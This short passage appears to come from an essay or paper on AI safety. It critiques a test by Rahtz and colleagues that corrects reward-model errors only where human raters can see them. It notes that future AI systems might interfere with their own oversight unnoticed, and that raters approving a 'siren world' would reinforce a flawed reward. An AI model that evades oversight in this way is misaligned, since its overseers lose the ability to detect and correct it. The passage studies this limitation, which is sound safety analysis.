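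This test corrects only mistakes that people can see. Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can recognize an unsafe state. They consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future AI systems that interfere with their own oversight without anyone noticing. Raters could easily see the edge in their arena, but the worst feature of a future society might take decades to appear or affect people the scenario never mentions. If raters approve a siren world, retraining will reinforce the reward model's high rating of that world.
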